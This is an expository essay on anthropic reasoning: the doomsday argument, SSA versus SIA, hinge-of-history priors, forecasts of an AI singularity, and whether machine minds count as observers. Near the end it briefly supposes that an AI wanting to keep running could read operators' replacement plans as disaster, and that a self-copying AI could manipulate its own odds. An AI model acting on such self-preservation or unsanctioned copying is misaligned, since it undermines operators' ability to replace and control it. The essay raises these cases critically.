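In our model R is 50.5, and half the people in a quiet history are early, so we multiply this likelihood by 1/2. This factor is the same for every f, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

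If every value of f is equally likely, the chance that our civilisation is long-lived starts at 50%. After we take our early position into account, it becomes 1/ln R − 1/(R − 1). If R is one million, this is about 7%, compared with one in a million under the ordinary argument. If R is 50.5, as in the model, it is 23%, compared with 2%.

Other priors give a much lower chance of survival. Gerig and colleagues consider a case in which each threat destroys half the civilisations that face it, and the number of threats is unknown but fairly probably large. With R at one billion, the chance of long-term survival is about four in a million. The shift is also as large as in the ordinary argument if all civilisations must share the same fate. In our model, if either all 1,000 histories contain a singularity, with a prior of 10%, or none does, the posterior is again 0.22%. Other civilisations therefore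 weaken the argument only to the extent that their fates can differ from ours.

### Does SIA cancel the argument?

The physicist Dennis Dieks was the first to object that we are more likely to exist at all if the human race is long-lived. Olum develops this into a defence of SIA. In his main thought experiment, an experimenter tosses a fair coin and places ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or 1,000 if tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

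If the experimenter drew the subjects at random from a large pool, taking part favours tails by 100 to one. Your low room number then favours heads by the same factor, leaving heads at 1/2. If the experimenter had guaranteed you a place whichever way the coin landed, taking part is no evidence about the coin, and the room number raises heads to 99%. The doomsday argument treats our existence like a guaranteed place. Olum objects that not everyone in the rooms could have had such a guarantee, because there are only ten places if the coin lands heads. Since everyone in the original problem is in the same situation, he thinks the random draw is the better comparison.

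He also points out a discontinuity in SSA. Suppose tails creates ten billion people and heads creates fewer. Before you see your room number, your probability of heads under SSA is 1/2 whether heads creates a million people or only one, but it drops to zero if heads creates nobody. Under SIA, the probability declines smoothly towards zero as the number of people heads creates falls. SSA's defenders could answer that the sudden drop is justified, because only a world with no observers is inconsistent with our evidence.

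Bostrom and Ćirković reply that Olum has not overcome the main objection to the self-indication assumption (SIA), which is that it makes the "presumptuous philosopher" confident that the universe is larger. Lacki adds that nobody starts by assuming that a galactic future is 10^20 times more probable than early extinction and then drops that assumption on learning the date.

In the model, SIA ends at the sensible-looking figure of 10%, but it gets there by way of 85%. A person who accepts that first step because it cancels the doomsday argument needs a reason not to take the same step in cosmology, where nothing cancels it. But anyone who rejects SIA can still reject the doomsday argument, since FNC and Bostrom's narrower classes of observer-moments also leave the model at 10%. (SIA leads to a pessimistic conclusion of its own when we ask why the sky looks empty.)

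In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) claims that a doomsday argument works even under SIA, and estimates the risk of global catastrophe at 0.2% a year. His calculation averages over the ways in which observers could be divided among civilisations. For example, 1,000 trillion observers could live in 100 civilisations of 10 trillion or in 5,000 civilisations of 200 billion. The second arrangement has 50 times as many people with any given low birth rank. SIA doesn't offset this, because both arrangements have the same total number of observers.

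The result depends on holding the total number of observers fixed. If we assume 1,000 civilisations under both theories, the theory with large civilisations implies 50 times as many observers, and SIA cancels the shift completely. Fixing the number of civilisations is easier to defend, because physics and biology seem more likely to determine how many planets produce intelligent life than how many observers there are in total. Gerig and colleagues also find that SIA cancels the doomsday argument, though they disagree about whether to accept SIA.

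### Who are the later observers?

The argument also depends on whether later people belong to our reference class. If the 10 trillion people after a singularity were outside it, only the 100 billion early people in a singularity history would count under SSA. The probability of a singularity would then rise to 18%, the same as if nobody lived after it.

Simpson regards the variety of reference classes as harmless. He compares birth rank with a ranking of everyone by the latitude of their birthplace, starting at the South Pole. Someone from Scotland who knew nothing about places further north could use their rank among Scots to estimate the number of Scots, and their rank among Europeans to estimate the number of Europeans. Each class gives an estimate of its own size, and the estimates needn't agree. For Simpson, the only mistake is to choose a class because it began recently. Few people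 have been born since the invention of nuclear weapons, but this is no reason to expect that few more will be.

Brewer and colleagues take a similar view. Alice can estimate the total number of *Homo sapiens* and, separately, the total for the whole genus *Homo*. Her birth rank is higher in the larger group, so her estimate for that group is higher too.

These replies remove the apparent contradiction between the estimates but leave open which reference class to use when asking whether trillions of thinking beings will exist. An estimate for *Homo sapiens* is of little use here, because our species could end while its successors, biological or not, grew into an enormous population. If the class included those successors, our early place in it would count against such a future under SSA.

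### Noon and more detailed hypotheses

Lacki's Noonday Argument parodies Gott's argument. A student asks how many people are yet to be born. The teacher replies that we shouldn't expect to be at the centre of history, any more than at the centre of the universe. Since 109 billion people have been born so far, the teacher is 95% confident that the number still to come is not between 98 and 119 billion, which allows for trillions of future people or none.

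If our position in history is random, the teacher's interval is as valid as Gott's. Gott leaves out the 5% of positions nearest the beginning and end, while the teacher leaves out the 5% nearest the middle. With the model's 100 billion early people, the teacher would rule out between about 90 and 111 billion later births. This excludes the quiet histories and allows the singularity histories, while Gott's interval for births does the opposite. We therefore learn little from a 95% interval unless we know why someone chose to leave out those positions.

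The parody doesn't affect Carter and Leslie's version of the doomsday argument, as Lacki accepts. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), each birth rank has a probability of 1/N, where N is the total number of people who will ever live. A larger total therefore makes our rank less probable, whether it is near the beginning, the middle or the end.

He answers that version by using more detailed hypotheses. Suppose the short history has one person and the long history has two. The first person is either Ann or Ben, and the second, if there is one, is either Cleo or Dev. There are then two detailed hypotheses for the short history, and Ann exists in one of them. There are four for the long history, and Ann exists in two. When Ann learns that she exists, she rules out half the hypotheses for each history, so neither history becomes more probable. Ann could not have been the second person,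 just as nobody with our memories of the twenty-first century could have been born in the Stone Age or in a distant interstellar future.

This resembles FNC. Under FIC, Ann's existence is equally probable in both histories, as Lacki calculates, but if she exists, she is certain to be selected in the short history and has only a 1/2 chance in the long one. The central disagreement is whether to include this probability of selection, and more detail about who Ann is can't settle it.

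Lacki argues against treating oneself as a random draw from all people because doing so seems to support solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. Someone who gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion, and then makes this assumption with 100 billion people, ends up 99% confident that nobody else is real. But Lacki's own method suggests dividing solipsism into a separate version for each person who might be the only real one. Spreading the one-in-a-billion probability evenly over 100 billion versions cancels the 100-billion-fold boost from the random draw. A history can't be divided in the same way, because its later people can't exist without its earlier ones. Defenders of the doomsday argument can therefore reject solipsism and keep their own conclusion.

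Lacki's full theory, which adds weights for the positions a person might occupy, also has problems. In one variant of Sleeping Beauty, the short experiment wakes her on either Monday or Tuesday and the long one wakes her on both. Whichever day she learns it is, she comes to favour the long experiment. Lacki leaves open which weights are correct.

### Can we be a sample from a future that isn't settled?

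Leslie uses a thought experiment to answer the objection that we can't have been drawn at random from a group whose later members don't exist yet. An experimenter plans to give emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 people in a later one. You receive an emerald and don't know which century you are in. If every recipient bets on the later century, 5,000 win and three lose, so you should bet that way. This advice is just as good even though the other 5,000 haven't been born when the first three make their bets.

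The story answers the objection that future people can't be part of a sample. But the plan guarantees that all 5,003 recipients will exist at some time, so it resembles the case in which every history in our model is real. Lacki therefore objects that the story doesn't represent the doomsday argument, in which the question is whether the later group will exist.

To make the cases match, suppose that a fair coin decides whether the later 5,000 people receive emeralds, and that you know you are one of the first three. Under SSA, your chance of being in the first group is 3/5,003 if there is a second group and 1 if there isn't, so you should be 99.9% confident that there won't be one. Under SIA or FNC, your probability stays at 1/2. Counting winning bets no longer shows which answer is right, because only people in the first group would bet on whether there will be a second group knowing that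 they are in the first.

The result is especially hard to accept if the experimenter hasn't tossed the coin yet, because it then resembles Eve's confidence that she won't conceive. In both cases, Leslie concedes that the argument is weaker when the future is truly undetermined. Lacki thinks this concession doesn't work, since under SSA the probability of having our birth rank is 1/N whether or not N is already fixed.

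Even if we allow Leslie's exception, it covers only part of our uncertainty about a singularity. We also don't know how hard it is to build a machine that can improve itself, or how dangerous such a machine would be. Those facts may already be settled, like the result of a coin toss that nobody has seen, and Leslie's exception doesn't prevent the shift for facts of that kind.

The argument would also have misled a Palaeolithic hunter-gatherer with a birth rank of one billion who, using Gott's interval, would have been 97.5% sure, wrongly, that fewer than 39 billion people were still to be born. Brewer and colleagues see nothing unusual in this, just as Bostrom saw nothing irrational in Adam's mistake. They also accept the reverse case, in which the last human alive should count her position as evidence that few people lived before her, although historical records would easily outweigh it.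 We have no records of the future to check our own estimate against.

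## Is it improbable that we live near a singularity?

The doomsday argument uses our position in history to estimate how many people will come after us. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), the essayist Freddie deBoer uses it in a simpler argument about how likely we are to see a great change. He takes our species to be about 250,000 years old and supposes that it will last another 50,000. A person who lives to 100 is alive for a three-thousandth of those 300,000 years, so deBoer thinks it very unlikely that the most important period in history falls within any given lifetime. Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, and deBoer wants us to assume in the same spirit that our own time is ordinary. He argues that anyone who says otherwise, such as people who expect AI to transform civilisation soon, needs extraordinary evidence.

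DeBoer says a 100-year life covers 0.33% of 300,000 years, but the correct figure is 0.033%. His figure would be about right for the chance that a life includes at least one of ten important moments scattered at random over that period. The chance also rises if the change takes a long time. A 100-year life overlaps with a 200-year upheaval if it begins within a particular 300-year window, and the chance of that is 0.1%.

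All these figures are small because they depend on the assumption that the change is equally likely in every year. That can't be right for a technological singularity, which requires technology that nobody had for almost all of those 300,000 years.

### Years, people and technical progress

In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, the blogger Scott Alexander tested the calendar argument on the past. He thinks humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, during deBoer's lifetime, when a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. By deBoer's reasoning this is an astonishing coincidence, but it is much less surprising given that nobody had nuclear weapons before 1945.

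Alexander, loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord, distinguishes three ways events might be spread over history, each of which places a different share of events within one recent lifetime.

| Events spread evenly over | Example | Share in one recent lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | The largest asteroid strike | 0.03% |
| People | The greatest playwright | 7% |
| Technical and economic progress | The most important invention so far | 15% |

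The 7% is the share of everyone born so far who is alive now. The 15% is an estimate of how much of all economic growth happened during deBoer's life. World output has risen from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year since he was born, so two-thirds of today's output is growth from his lifetime. But a tenfold rise in harvests mattered a great deal when harvests were small, so Alexander prefers a logarithmic scale, on which equal percentage increases count equally. On that scale, about 20% of all growth in output happened during deBoer's life. For total factor productivity, which is output that economists can't attribute to extra labour or capital, Alexander estimates 15% by eye from a published paper.

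He then adopts Hanson's definition of a singularity as an economic change on the scale of the shift to farming or industry. There have been two of those, so he doubles the 15% and gets a prior of about 30% for a singularity in one's lifetime.

Doubling 15% gives the expected number of events, 0.3, rather than the probability of at least one. If two events fall at random over all past progress, the probability that at least one lands in a stretch containing 15% of it is 1 − 0.85², or 28%, so the error is small. A bigger problem is that the calculation describes the past. To use it as a forecast, we have to assume that revolutions will keep occurring at the same rate per unit of progress and that the coming lifetime will bring as much progress as the last one. Under both assumptions, the probability of at least one revolution is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. If the coming lifetime brings half as much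 progress, the probability falls to 14%. Two past events are also very little data for estimating a rate.

The share also depends on the starting point. A threefold rise in output is 20% of all logarithmic growth only if the economy has grown about 240-fold since the beginning. If the economy started ten times smaller, the share drops to 14%. Alexander says that framing the question differently could change his results by a factor of two or three, which allows anything from about 10% to 90%.

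The 30% is therefore a rough guess, but Alexander is right to measure by progress instead of years. Even a prior of 5% would be 150 times deBoer's corrected figure.

Under SSA, our early position is evidence against a singularity followed by a very large population, so Alexander goes too far when he says that anthropic reasoning, properly understood, provides no argument against a singularity. But this doesn't support deBoer's claim that any particular century is an unlikely time for the change to happen.

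### Has progress already slowed?

In a reply titled *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, deBoer relies on the economist Robert Gordon's history of American growth, which contrasts the century from 1870 to 1970 with the slower decades since. An American taken from the 1910s to 1960 would find running water, electric light, refrigerators and cars in most homes, and infant mortality would have fallen from about 15% to 2.6%. Someone taken from 1960 to 2010 would mostly find better versions of the same things, with infant mortality down to 0.6%. If progress has slowed this much, deBoer sees little reason to expect it to climb exponentially towards a singularity.

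A slowdown is a good reason to lower Alexander's estimate, though perhaps only to the 14% we get by halving future progress. His productivity figure already includes the slow decades. As deBoer acknowledges, part of the slowdown in his list is a ceiling effect, because a country can bring electricity to its homes only once. Slow growth in household comforts also doesn't rule out a sudden jump from a new technology, since growth was slow before the Industrial Revolution too.

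DeBoer's history also counts against his principle. On his account, a person who lived from 1870 to 1970 saw daily life change more than it has in the fifty years since. Yet by his calendar calculation, that person should have bet 3,000 to one against living in the most important century. He objects that people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had as much reason as we do to think their times extraordinary, but if his description of those years is accurate, many of them would have been right.

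### Are we among the most influential people ever?

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live "during the hinge of history". In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) tries to make this claim precise enough to test. His argument concerns power, and we could live close to a great change without having any power over it.

MacAskill measures the influence of a time by how much expected good a person could do then by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. This definition suits his practical question of whether people who care about the distant future should give money away now or save it. At a real return of 5% a year, savings grow 17,000-fold in 200 years, so giving now makes sense only if opportunities today are unusually good. He assesses a version of Parfit's claim in which we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number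 of people who will ever live.

MacAskill sets the prior with the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Your prior probability of being among the 1,000 strongest people in the United Kingdom is 1,000 divided by its population, and he applies the same rule to influence. If there will be a trillion trillion people, your prior probability of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With only 100 trillion people, it is one in 100 million. To raise that to one in ten, we would need evidence about 10 million times as probable if you are among that million as if you are not. For a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance, the equivalent factor is around three. The arguments that AI or engineered diseases make this century decisive are informal, and MacAskill doubts that they could be millions of times stronger than a good trial.

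He also argues from past trends. A well-educated European in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future would have done better to pass their money on to us, because we know far more science and, he thinks, have better moral views. Knowledge will probably keep improving, so later people should be better placed to help than we are.

MacAskill takes seriously two features that make our time unusual. Humanity lives on a single planet, so one disaster could ruin its only home, and one person can quickly reach almost everyone else. The economy is also growing at a rate that can't last. If it grew at only 2% a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. If the future depends on how people handle a few critical technologies, people are more likely to invent one of those technologies during a period of rapid progress. He considers this the best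 argument against his position, and because of it he thinks the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, though he sees no strong reason to think they are alive today.

### The average of 1/N

Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought our time decisive because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version of the claim includes a vast future population. If we knew that version to be true, we would also know that humanity survives, and preventing extinction this century would not be urgent. Mogensen suggests claiming instead that the *expected* number of people is astronomical, which is consistent with a serious risk that there will be few.

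This change undermines the tiny prior. Let N be the number of people who will ever live. For each possible N, the chance that you are the single most influential of them is 1/N under SSA. When N is uncertain, we have to average these chances:

P(you are the most influential) = Σ P(N = n) × 1/n = E(1/N)

The correct prior is the average of 1/N over the possible total populations, weighted by credence. This can be very different from 1/E(N), the reciprocal of the expected population. Suppose you give equal credence to a total of 200 billion people and a total of 10 quadrillion. The average of one in 200 billion and one in 10 quadrillion is 2.5 × 10^−12. The expected population is about 5 quadrillion, and its reciprocal is 2 × 10^−16, which is 12,500 times smaller than the correct prior. The gap arises because large populations dominate E(N) but contribute little to the average of 1/N.

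The correction supports Parfit's claim less than its size suggests. Almost all of the 2.5 × 10^−12 comes from the possibility that there are only 200 billion people. The chance that there are 10 quadrillion people and you are the most influential of them is 5 × 10^−17, a fifty-thousandth of the total. MacAskill's own version of the claim, which assumes the vast population, is therefore as improbable as he said. But he can't infer from the mere possibility of a vast future that we almost certainly lack influence.

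Mogensen also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts time spent increasing the number of altruists as investment, but he seems to count promoting lasting values in 1600 as direct spending. Calling everything done for the sake of the distant future an investment wouldn't fix this, because the people who care most about that future would then always be investing and would have nothing to decide. The argument from past trends has a related gap, because the growing value of direct spending gives us no reason to save if investing has become more valuable at the same rate.

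That argument also implies that we are more influential than everyone before us. Under SSA, the prior probability of being among the million most influential of the first 100 billion people is one in 100,000. MacAskill still believes, based on some general facts about the history of science and morals, that we rank that high. He evidently thinks informal evidence can overcome a fairly low prior.

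### Influence may not be spread evenly over time

MacAskill's prior gives each person the same chance of being among the most influential, regardless of when they live. This is reasonable for traits like strength or a sense of humour, but influence over the future depends on when someone lives, because people can affect only what comes after them, and a species can go extinct only once. A small population on one planet is also easier to destroy, or to steer, than one scattered among stars too far apart for their inhabitants to reach each other. If humanity has a long future, we know we are near its beginning, where its most influential people could easily be concentrated.

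Suppose there will be 10 quadrillion people and that the most influential generation contains 10 billion of them. A randomly chosen person has a one in a million chance of belonging to it. Suppose also that there is only a 10% chance that this generation falls among the first 200 billion people. Someone who knows they are one of those 200 billion has a one in 200 chance (10% × 10/200) of belonging to it. Most of the original improbability came from being among the first 200 billion people, which has a chance of one in 50,000. We already accept that we are this early, because we know that humans have not settled other planets.

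Ord proposes a prior that favours early people. MacAskill objects that it depends heavily on the reference class and would have predicted that the most influential people were very likely in the past. He also points out that the first person has only about twice as many successors as the median person, so the number of later lives at stake can't explain much. That is correct, but there are other reasons to expect influence to come early, such as the fragility of a small population. His better reply is that those reasons apply equally to the next few centuries. In the example, they raise the probability from one in a million to one in 200, and any further increase has to come from evidence about particular technologies and their timing.

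### Doomsday rings twice

If we seem unusually important, that might be evidence that humanity will die out soon. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, defines a person's importance as the largest expected difference that any action open to them could make to the value of history. Suppose that 10 billion people live through a period in which humanity will either destroy itself or secure its future, and that nobody else is as important. If humanity dies out soon, after 100 billion births in all, those people are the most important 10% of all humans. If it survives and the total reaches 100 trillion, they are the top 0.01%.

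Under SSA, being one of them is 1,000 times as probable if humanity dies out soon. Riley Harris, in *Summary*, expresses this effect in odds. A 5% chance of extinction is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying by 1,000 gives odds of 1,000 to 19, or a 98% chance.

This has the same form as the original doomsday argument, with importance in place of birth rank. Mogensen believes it is stronger because the self-indication assumption (SIA) cancels the original but not this version. Under SIA, the long future starts with 1,000 times the weight of the short one. You then notice that you are here now, at a place and time that somebody occupies whichever future comes. This favours the short future by 1,000 to one, which cancels the extra weight. Learning your birth rank then adds nothing, because anyone at this place and time must be early. But you can't infer from being here now that you are important,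 so Mogensen treats your importance as new evidence for the short future, after SIA's extra weight has already been cancelled.

That step fails in his own example. If somebody occupies your place and time whichever future comes, you are one of the first 100 billion people. Ten billion of them are important whether or not trillions more are born later, so your chance of being important is 10% on both hypotheses, and learning that you are important doesn't change their relative probability. Under SIA, we multiply each prior by the number of people who have your evidence. That number is 10 billion in either case, so the probability of extinction stays at 5%. A person who uses SSA alone does reach 98%, but they reach it from their birth rank, and learning that they are important doesn't raise it further.

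The weakest factual premise is that people like us can change the odds of extinction at all. Perhaps individual actions make no difference within large institutions, and we are powerless to prevent extinction. We would then be no more important than most later people, and the argument would give us no reason to expect extinction. Mogensen leans towards this response. He also considers the possibility that the danger never passes, so our time isn't special. But at a constant risk of 15% a century, extinction is more likely than not within 450 years and more than 99% likely within 3,000.

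Giving up the premise about our power doesn't make a singularity any less likely to be near. Triceratops lived at a turning point even though they had no influence over the asteroid.

### A low prior can meet strong evidence

DeBoer and MacAskill both argue from a low prior that we should be very hard to convince. That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about one in 10^68, but we believe what we see when the cards are dealt face up. Alexander points out that only 0.05% of people are born in Los Angeles, but that seeing the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward would be enough to show that a baby was one of them.

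MacAskill anticipates this by distinguishing claims that are merely improbable from claims that are also "fishy". If a deck of cards is dealt in perfect order, we should suspect that nobody shuffled it. If we conclude that we live at the most important time in history, we should likewise suspect a mistake, because events around us are more vivid than those of other centuries, and people who want the world to take extinction seriously have a motive to exaggerate the danger.

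Divide deBoer's 300,000 years into 3,000 lifetimes, and suppose that one of them contains a singularity and that people living then have convincing evidence of it. If people in 300 other lifetimes have evidence that looks just as good, only one convinced generation in 301 is right. If people in only two other lifetimes do, one in three is right. The prior is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the number of false alarms.

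DeBoer's best evidence is a set of false alarms. His later essay *The Rage of the AI Guy* describes the Xhosa girl whose prophecy led her people to slaughter their cattle; the Jacobins, who expected a republic of perfect virtue; and the Human Genome Project, which some futurists thought would lead to an end to death. These examples show that a strong feeling of living at a turning point is almost worthless as evidence, because people in ordinary times have it too. They are much less useful for judging forecasts based on measured trends in what machines can do, since the Xhosa and the Jacobins had no such measurements. The genome project is the closest comparison, because its supporters were scientists with real results. Estimating how often such forecasts fail would require counting many of them, including the successful ones.

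MacAskill has since changed his mind about how to weigh this kind of evidence. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he contrasts the "outside view", on which we should expect broad trends to continue, with reasoning from the details of how something works. He had been comparing their predictions informally, and he thinks detailed reasoning did better on the spread of COVID-19, solar power and AI. He wishes he had kept a formal record, which would have been more reliable because we remember striking successes more easily than failures. He also gives a reason to think the next five to ten years are special, which is that investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, and this can happen only once. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) accordingly treats a century of technological progress compressed into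 a few years as something to prepare for now. He has kept the question of influence separate, however. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists a January 2026 article he wrote with Mia Taylor, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*.

### What people were forecasting in 2026

Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, rising to 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, writes of "living through the singularity" and reports that AI is starting to cause large changes at Anthropic, though he is not a neutral observer, having co-founded the company. MacAskill acknowledged in his interview that superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, mostly didn't share his expectations. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*,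 has bet $5,000 against $1,000 that world output will neither quadruple nor halve from its 2024 level by the end of 2044. Karnofsky breaks even if the chance of such a change is one in six, although he believes his side would have lost in every previous 20-year period. DeBoer has offered Alexander a wager, quoted by Arnold Kling in *AI and the Economy*, that the economy will remain basically "normal" until February 2029. The terms, as the forum user zeshen lists them in *zeshen's shortform*, include American unemployment of no more than 18% and productivity growth of no more than 20% over three years. Productivity could grow by 6% a year, roughly three times its long-run average, and stay within that limit. Alexander gives AI only a 50% chance of reaching his threshold by 2034, so deBoer could easily win the wager without proving him wrong.

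## Do machine minds and simulated people count among the observers we could have been?

If technology produces minds far greater than ours, they may have most of the conscious experience there will ever be. We could then ask why we are humans and not machines. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (Pereira, 2017) treats the fact that we are human as evidence that such machines will be rare or will never exist.

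Pereira follows the philosopher David Chalmers in defining a superintelligence as a machine that surpasses the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human surpasses a mouse. He argues that if we create one such machine, we or the machine will create many more, and together they will have most of the world's conscious experience. But he also argues that we should expect our own experience to be typical, and it is human. So superintelligent machines probably don't have most of the experience, and we probably won't create even one. The conclusion is the same if a single machine keeps growing instead of building others.

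Pereira thinks this makes human-level AI less likely too, because it is a step on the way to superintelligence. In the same way, learning that a road is less than 100 miles long should make you less confident that it is at least ten miles long. He gives no figures, and allows that the chance of human-level AI could still be above 50%.

### Why we are not mice

Humans are already untypical if every conscious being counts equally, because the other animals that are plausibly conscious vastly outnumber us. We remain untypical if we count observer-moments instead, because mice have those too. Pereira therefore weights each moment by the amount of consciousness in it, and calls the result the super-strong self-sampling assumption. He compares it to the Earth's surface, where water is more typical than land even though there are more countries than oceans. Like Gunter's variable weights, this avoids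 drawing a sharp line between observers and everything else.

Whether this makes us typical depends on numbers nobody has. Suppose there are 1,000 other conscious animals for each person. Humans have half of all experience only if a person has 1,000 times as much as the average animal. If a person has ten times as much, the human share is about 1%. Pereira suggests we might one day measure the amount of experience using Φ, a quantity from integrated information theory. The theory identifies consciousness with the degree to which a system's parts form an integrated whole.

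The weights are also chosen to make us typical, so the fact that they do is not evidence for them. We could get the same result by assuming that animals aren't conscious, or by leaving them out of the reference class. We could also accept that we are unusual.

The argument about machines can be made without the weights, though. Suppose that all minds count equally, and that superintelligent machines would add a million minds for each person. If no animals are conscious, a random mind is about a million times as likely to be human if the machines never exist as if they do. With 1,000 conscious animals for each person, the ratio is still about 1,000. Conscious animals therefore weaken Pereira's conclusion but don't remove it.

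### Few machines, or unconscious ones

Pereira's claim that one machine would lead to many is a guess, since people might build only a few or use most of their computers for something else. He replies that even a few machines could outlast a fragile human race and so accumulate most of the experience.

The claim that the machines would be conscious is harder to defend. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows English instructions for answering Chinese questions. People outside think he understands the language, but he doesn't. Searle concluded that a digital computer, which also only manipulates symbols, can't understand anything either. Pereira answers that brains understand things even though single neurons don't. He adds that Searle regards the brain as a kind of machine, so engineers might build a conscious machine by copying biology.

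*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) sorts the objections to computer consciousness into four families and replies to each. It argues that a simulation can be conscious only if the computer's working parts themselves carry the causal structure that matters, and that an outside observer's description of them isn't enough. It also argues that critics who think consciousness requires something more, such as a biological process, have to specify what it is.

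One of the objections there draws on integrated information theory, whose supporters generally hold that conventional computers have very little Φ, whatever software they run. If Pereira measured consciousness by Φ, superintelligent software on ordinary hardware might add almost nothing to the total, and his argument would give us no reason to expect that nobody will build it. Even on other theories, a mind could be a million times better at solving problems without having a million times as much experience.

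His conclusion about "we" also needs qualifying. He acknowledges that the argument concerns intelligent species everywhere and that superintelligence may be rare among them. If there are many such species, our being human is evidence about how often they create conscious superintelligence, and it bears on Earth's future only through that frequency, as in the "universal doomsday" argument. If superintelligent machines are outside our reference class, our being human doesn't shift the probabilities. Under SIA, the extra weight given to a world full of machine minds exactly cancels the improbability of being human in it.

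### Will the machines be absent or unconscious?

A post on an internet forum, *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious*, draws a different conclusion from the same premises. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most tasks. If AGI is conscious, escapes human control and fills the future, almost all observers who ever exist will be machines. We are not machines, so the post infers that AGI will probably not be conscious. Its author calls the idea a musing and is more inclined to think that anthropic reasoning can't predict a civilisation's future from inside that civilisation.

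We can compare the two conclusions by giving each possibility a prior probability. We leave animals aside and assume that the chance of having a human experience equals the human share of all experience.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of a human experience | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligent machines | 40% | 1 | 61.5% |
| Machines exist, but none are conscious | 20% | 1 | 30.8% |
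| Conscious machines have as much experience as humans | 10% | 1/2 | 7.7% |
| Conscious machines have a million times as much | 30% | one in a million | under 0.0001% |

The probability that superintelligent machines will exist falls from 60% to about 38%, the kind of result Pereira wanted. Now suppose someone else starts with 5% for no machines and 55% for unconscious ones, and agrees about the rest. The probability that the machines will exist falls only from 95% to 92%, and the probability that they exist and are unconscious rises to 85%. Both people have used the same evidence correctly. A human experience is certain whether there are no machines or only unconscious ones, so typicality cannot change the odds between those two possibilities. Choosing between them requires engineering and a theory of consciousness.

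In a thought experiment from one reply to the post, 100 billion humans in each of two universes build AGI and then die out. The AGI becomes 10^50 conscious minds in one universe and has no experience in the other. A human who uses SSA concludes, with odds of 10^39 to one, that the AGI is unconscious. The reply's objection is that half of the humans who reason this way will be wrong. As with the 1,000 histories, that is true only if both universes are real, and in that case a user of SSA would also put the probability that the AGI is unconscious at 1/2.

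Brewer and colleagues note that under full indexical conditioning (FIC), being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans are a large share of all beings conscious now. As with Alice and the Welsh, someone who starts with an even spread of probability over the possible shares ends up 3/4 confident that humans are the majority. Solipsism fits the evidence best, because you would then be the entire conscious population, but it can still be very improbable if its prior is low enough.

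The evidence is weak only if we begin with that even spread of shares. Suppose instead that we compare two hypotheses, that insects are conscious or that they aren't, and that there are a billion insects for each person. If all observers count equally, the fact that we are human favours unconscious insects by a billion to one, without any study of insects. This is as hard to accept as the argument that Jupiter must be empty because we are human. Pereira's weights would weaken the conclusion, since an insect might count for very little. Brewer and colleagues also point out that a reference class need not involve consciousness. We can treat a rock as representative of rocks, and reason about life in the universe without deciding whether dogs, ants or language models have experiences.

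### What would an early AI conclude?

A conscious AI could apply the doomsday argument to itself. Suppose it is the thousandth AI to count as an observer, and it uses the prior implicit in Gott's version, where the chance that the total exceeds N is its rank divided by N. It will be 95% confident that there will never be more than 20,000 AIs. If the number of AIs doubles every year, it will reach that limit in a little over four years. The AI will also give even odds that the number never doubles again.

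If the AI counts humans as well, its rank is about 100 billion and its 95% limit is 2 trillion. That leaves room for 1.9 trillion more observers, nearly all of whom could be AIs. Gott's reasoning therefore gives the AI very different answers about whether there will be more than 20,000 AIs, depending on whom it counts.

A machine mind may not have a definite rank among observers. If one program holds a million ten-minute conversations at once, it might count as one observer or as a million observers that each last ten minutes.

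An AI may have much better evidence than its rank about how many AIs will come after it. For example, it might be able to read its operators' order for the computers that will run a million copies next year. Having few successors also wouldn't necessarily mean a disaster, since operators might replace thousands of short-lived programs with one that runs for centuries. But an AI that trusted the argument and wanted to keep running could mistake ordinary plans to replace it for a sign of approaching disaster.

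An AI that could copy itself would also be well placed to try Adam's trick with the deer. Suppose it is the only member of its reference class, and it firmly resolves to make a million copies of itself unless a fair coin lands heads. Under SSA, it should give odds of a million to one that the coin will land heads. Few people would want a machine to make decisions this way. Under SIA it wouldn't, because the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

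### Bostrom's simulation argument

Pereira doubted that simulated people could keep human-like experience common in an age of superintelligence. A computer can't simulate its whole universe in real time, because it would have to simulate itself as well. The simulations described in Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003) require much less than a whole universe. They reproduce people's brains in detail and fill in the surroundings only where somebody is looking.

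Bostrom assumes that a computer would be conscious if it copied the processes of a human brain closely enough, perhaps down to individual synapses. He estimates that running one brain takes 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second, and that an ancestor simulation, which covers the mental life of everyone in a civilisation's past, takes 10^33 to 10^36 operations in all. (Multiplying his figures for one brain by 100 billion lives of 30 years gives about ten times as much, which makes no difference to the argument.) A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations a second, so it could run an ancestor simulation in a tiny fraction of a second.

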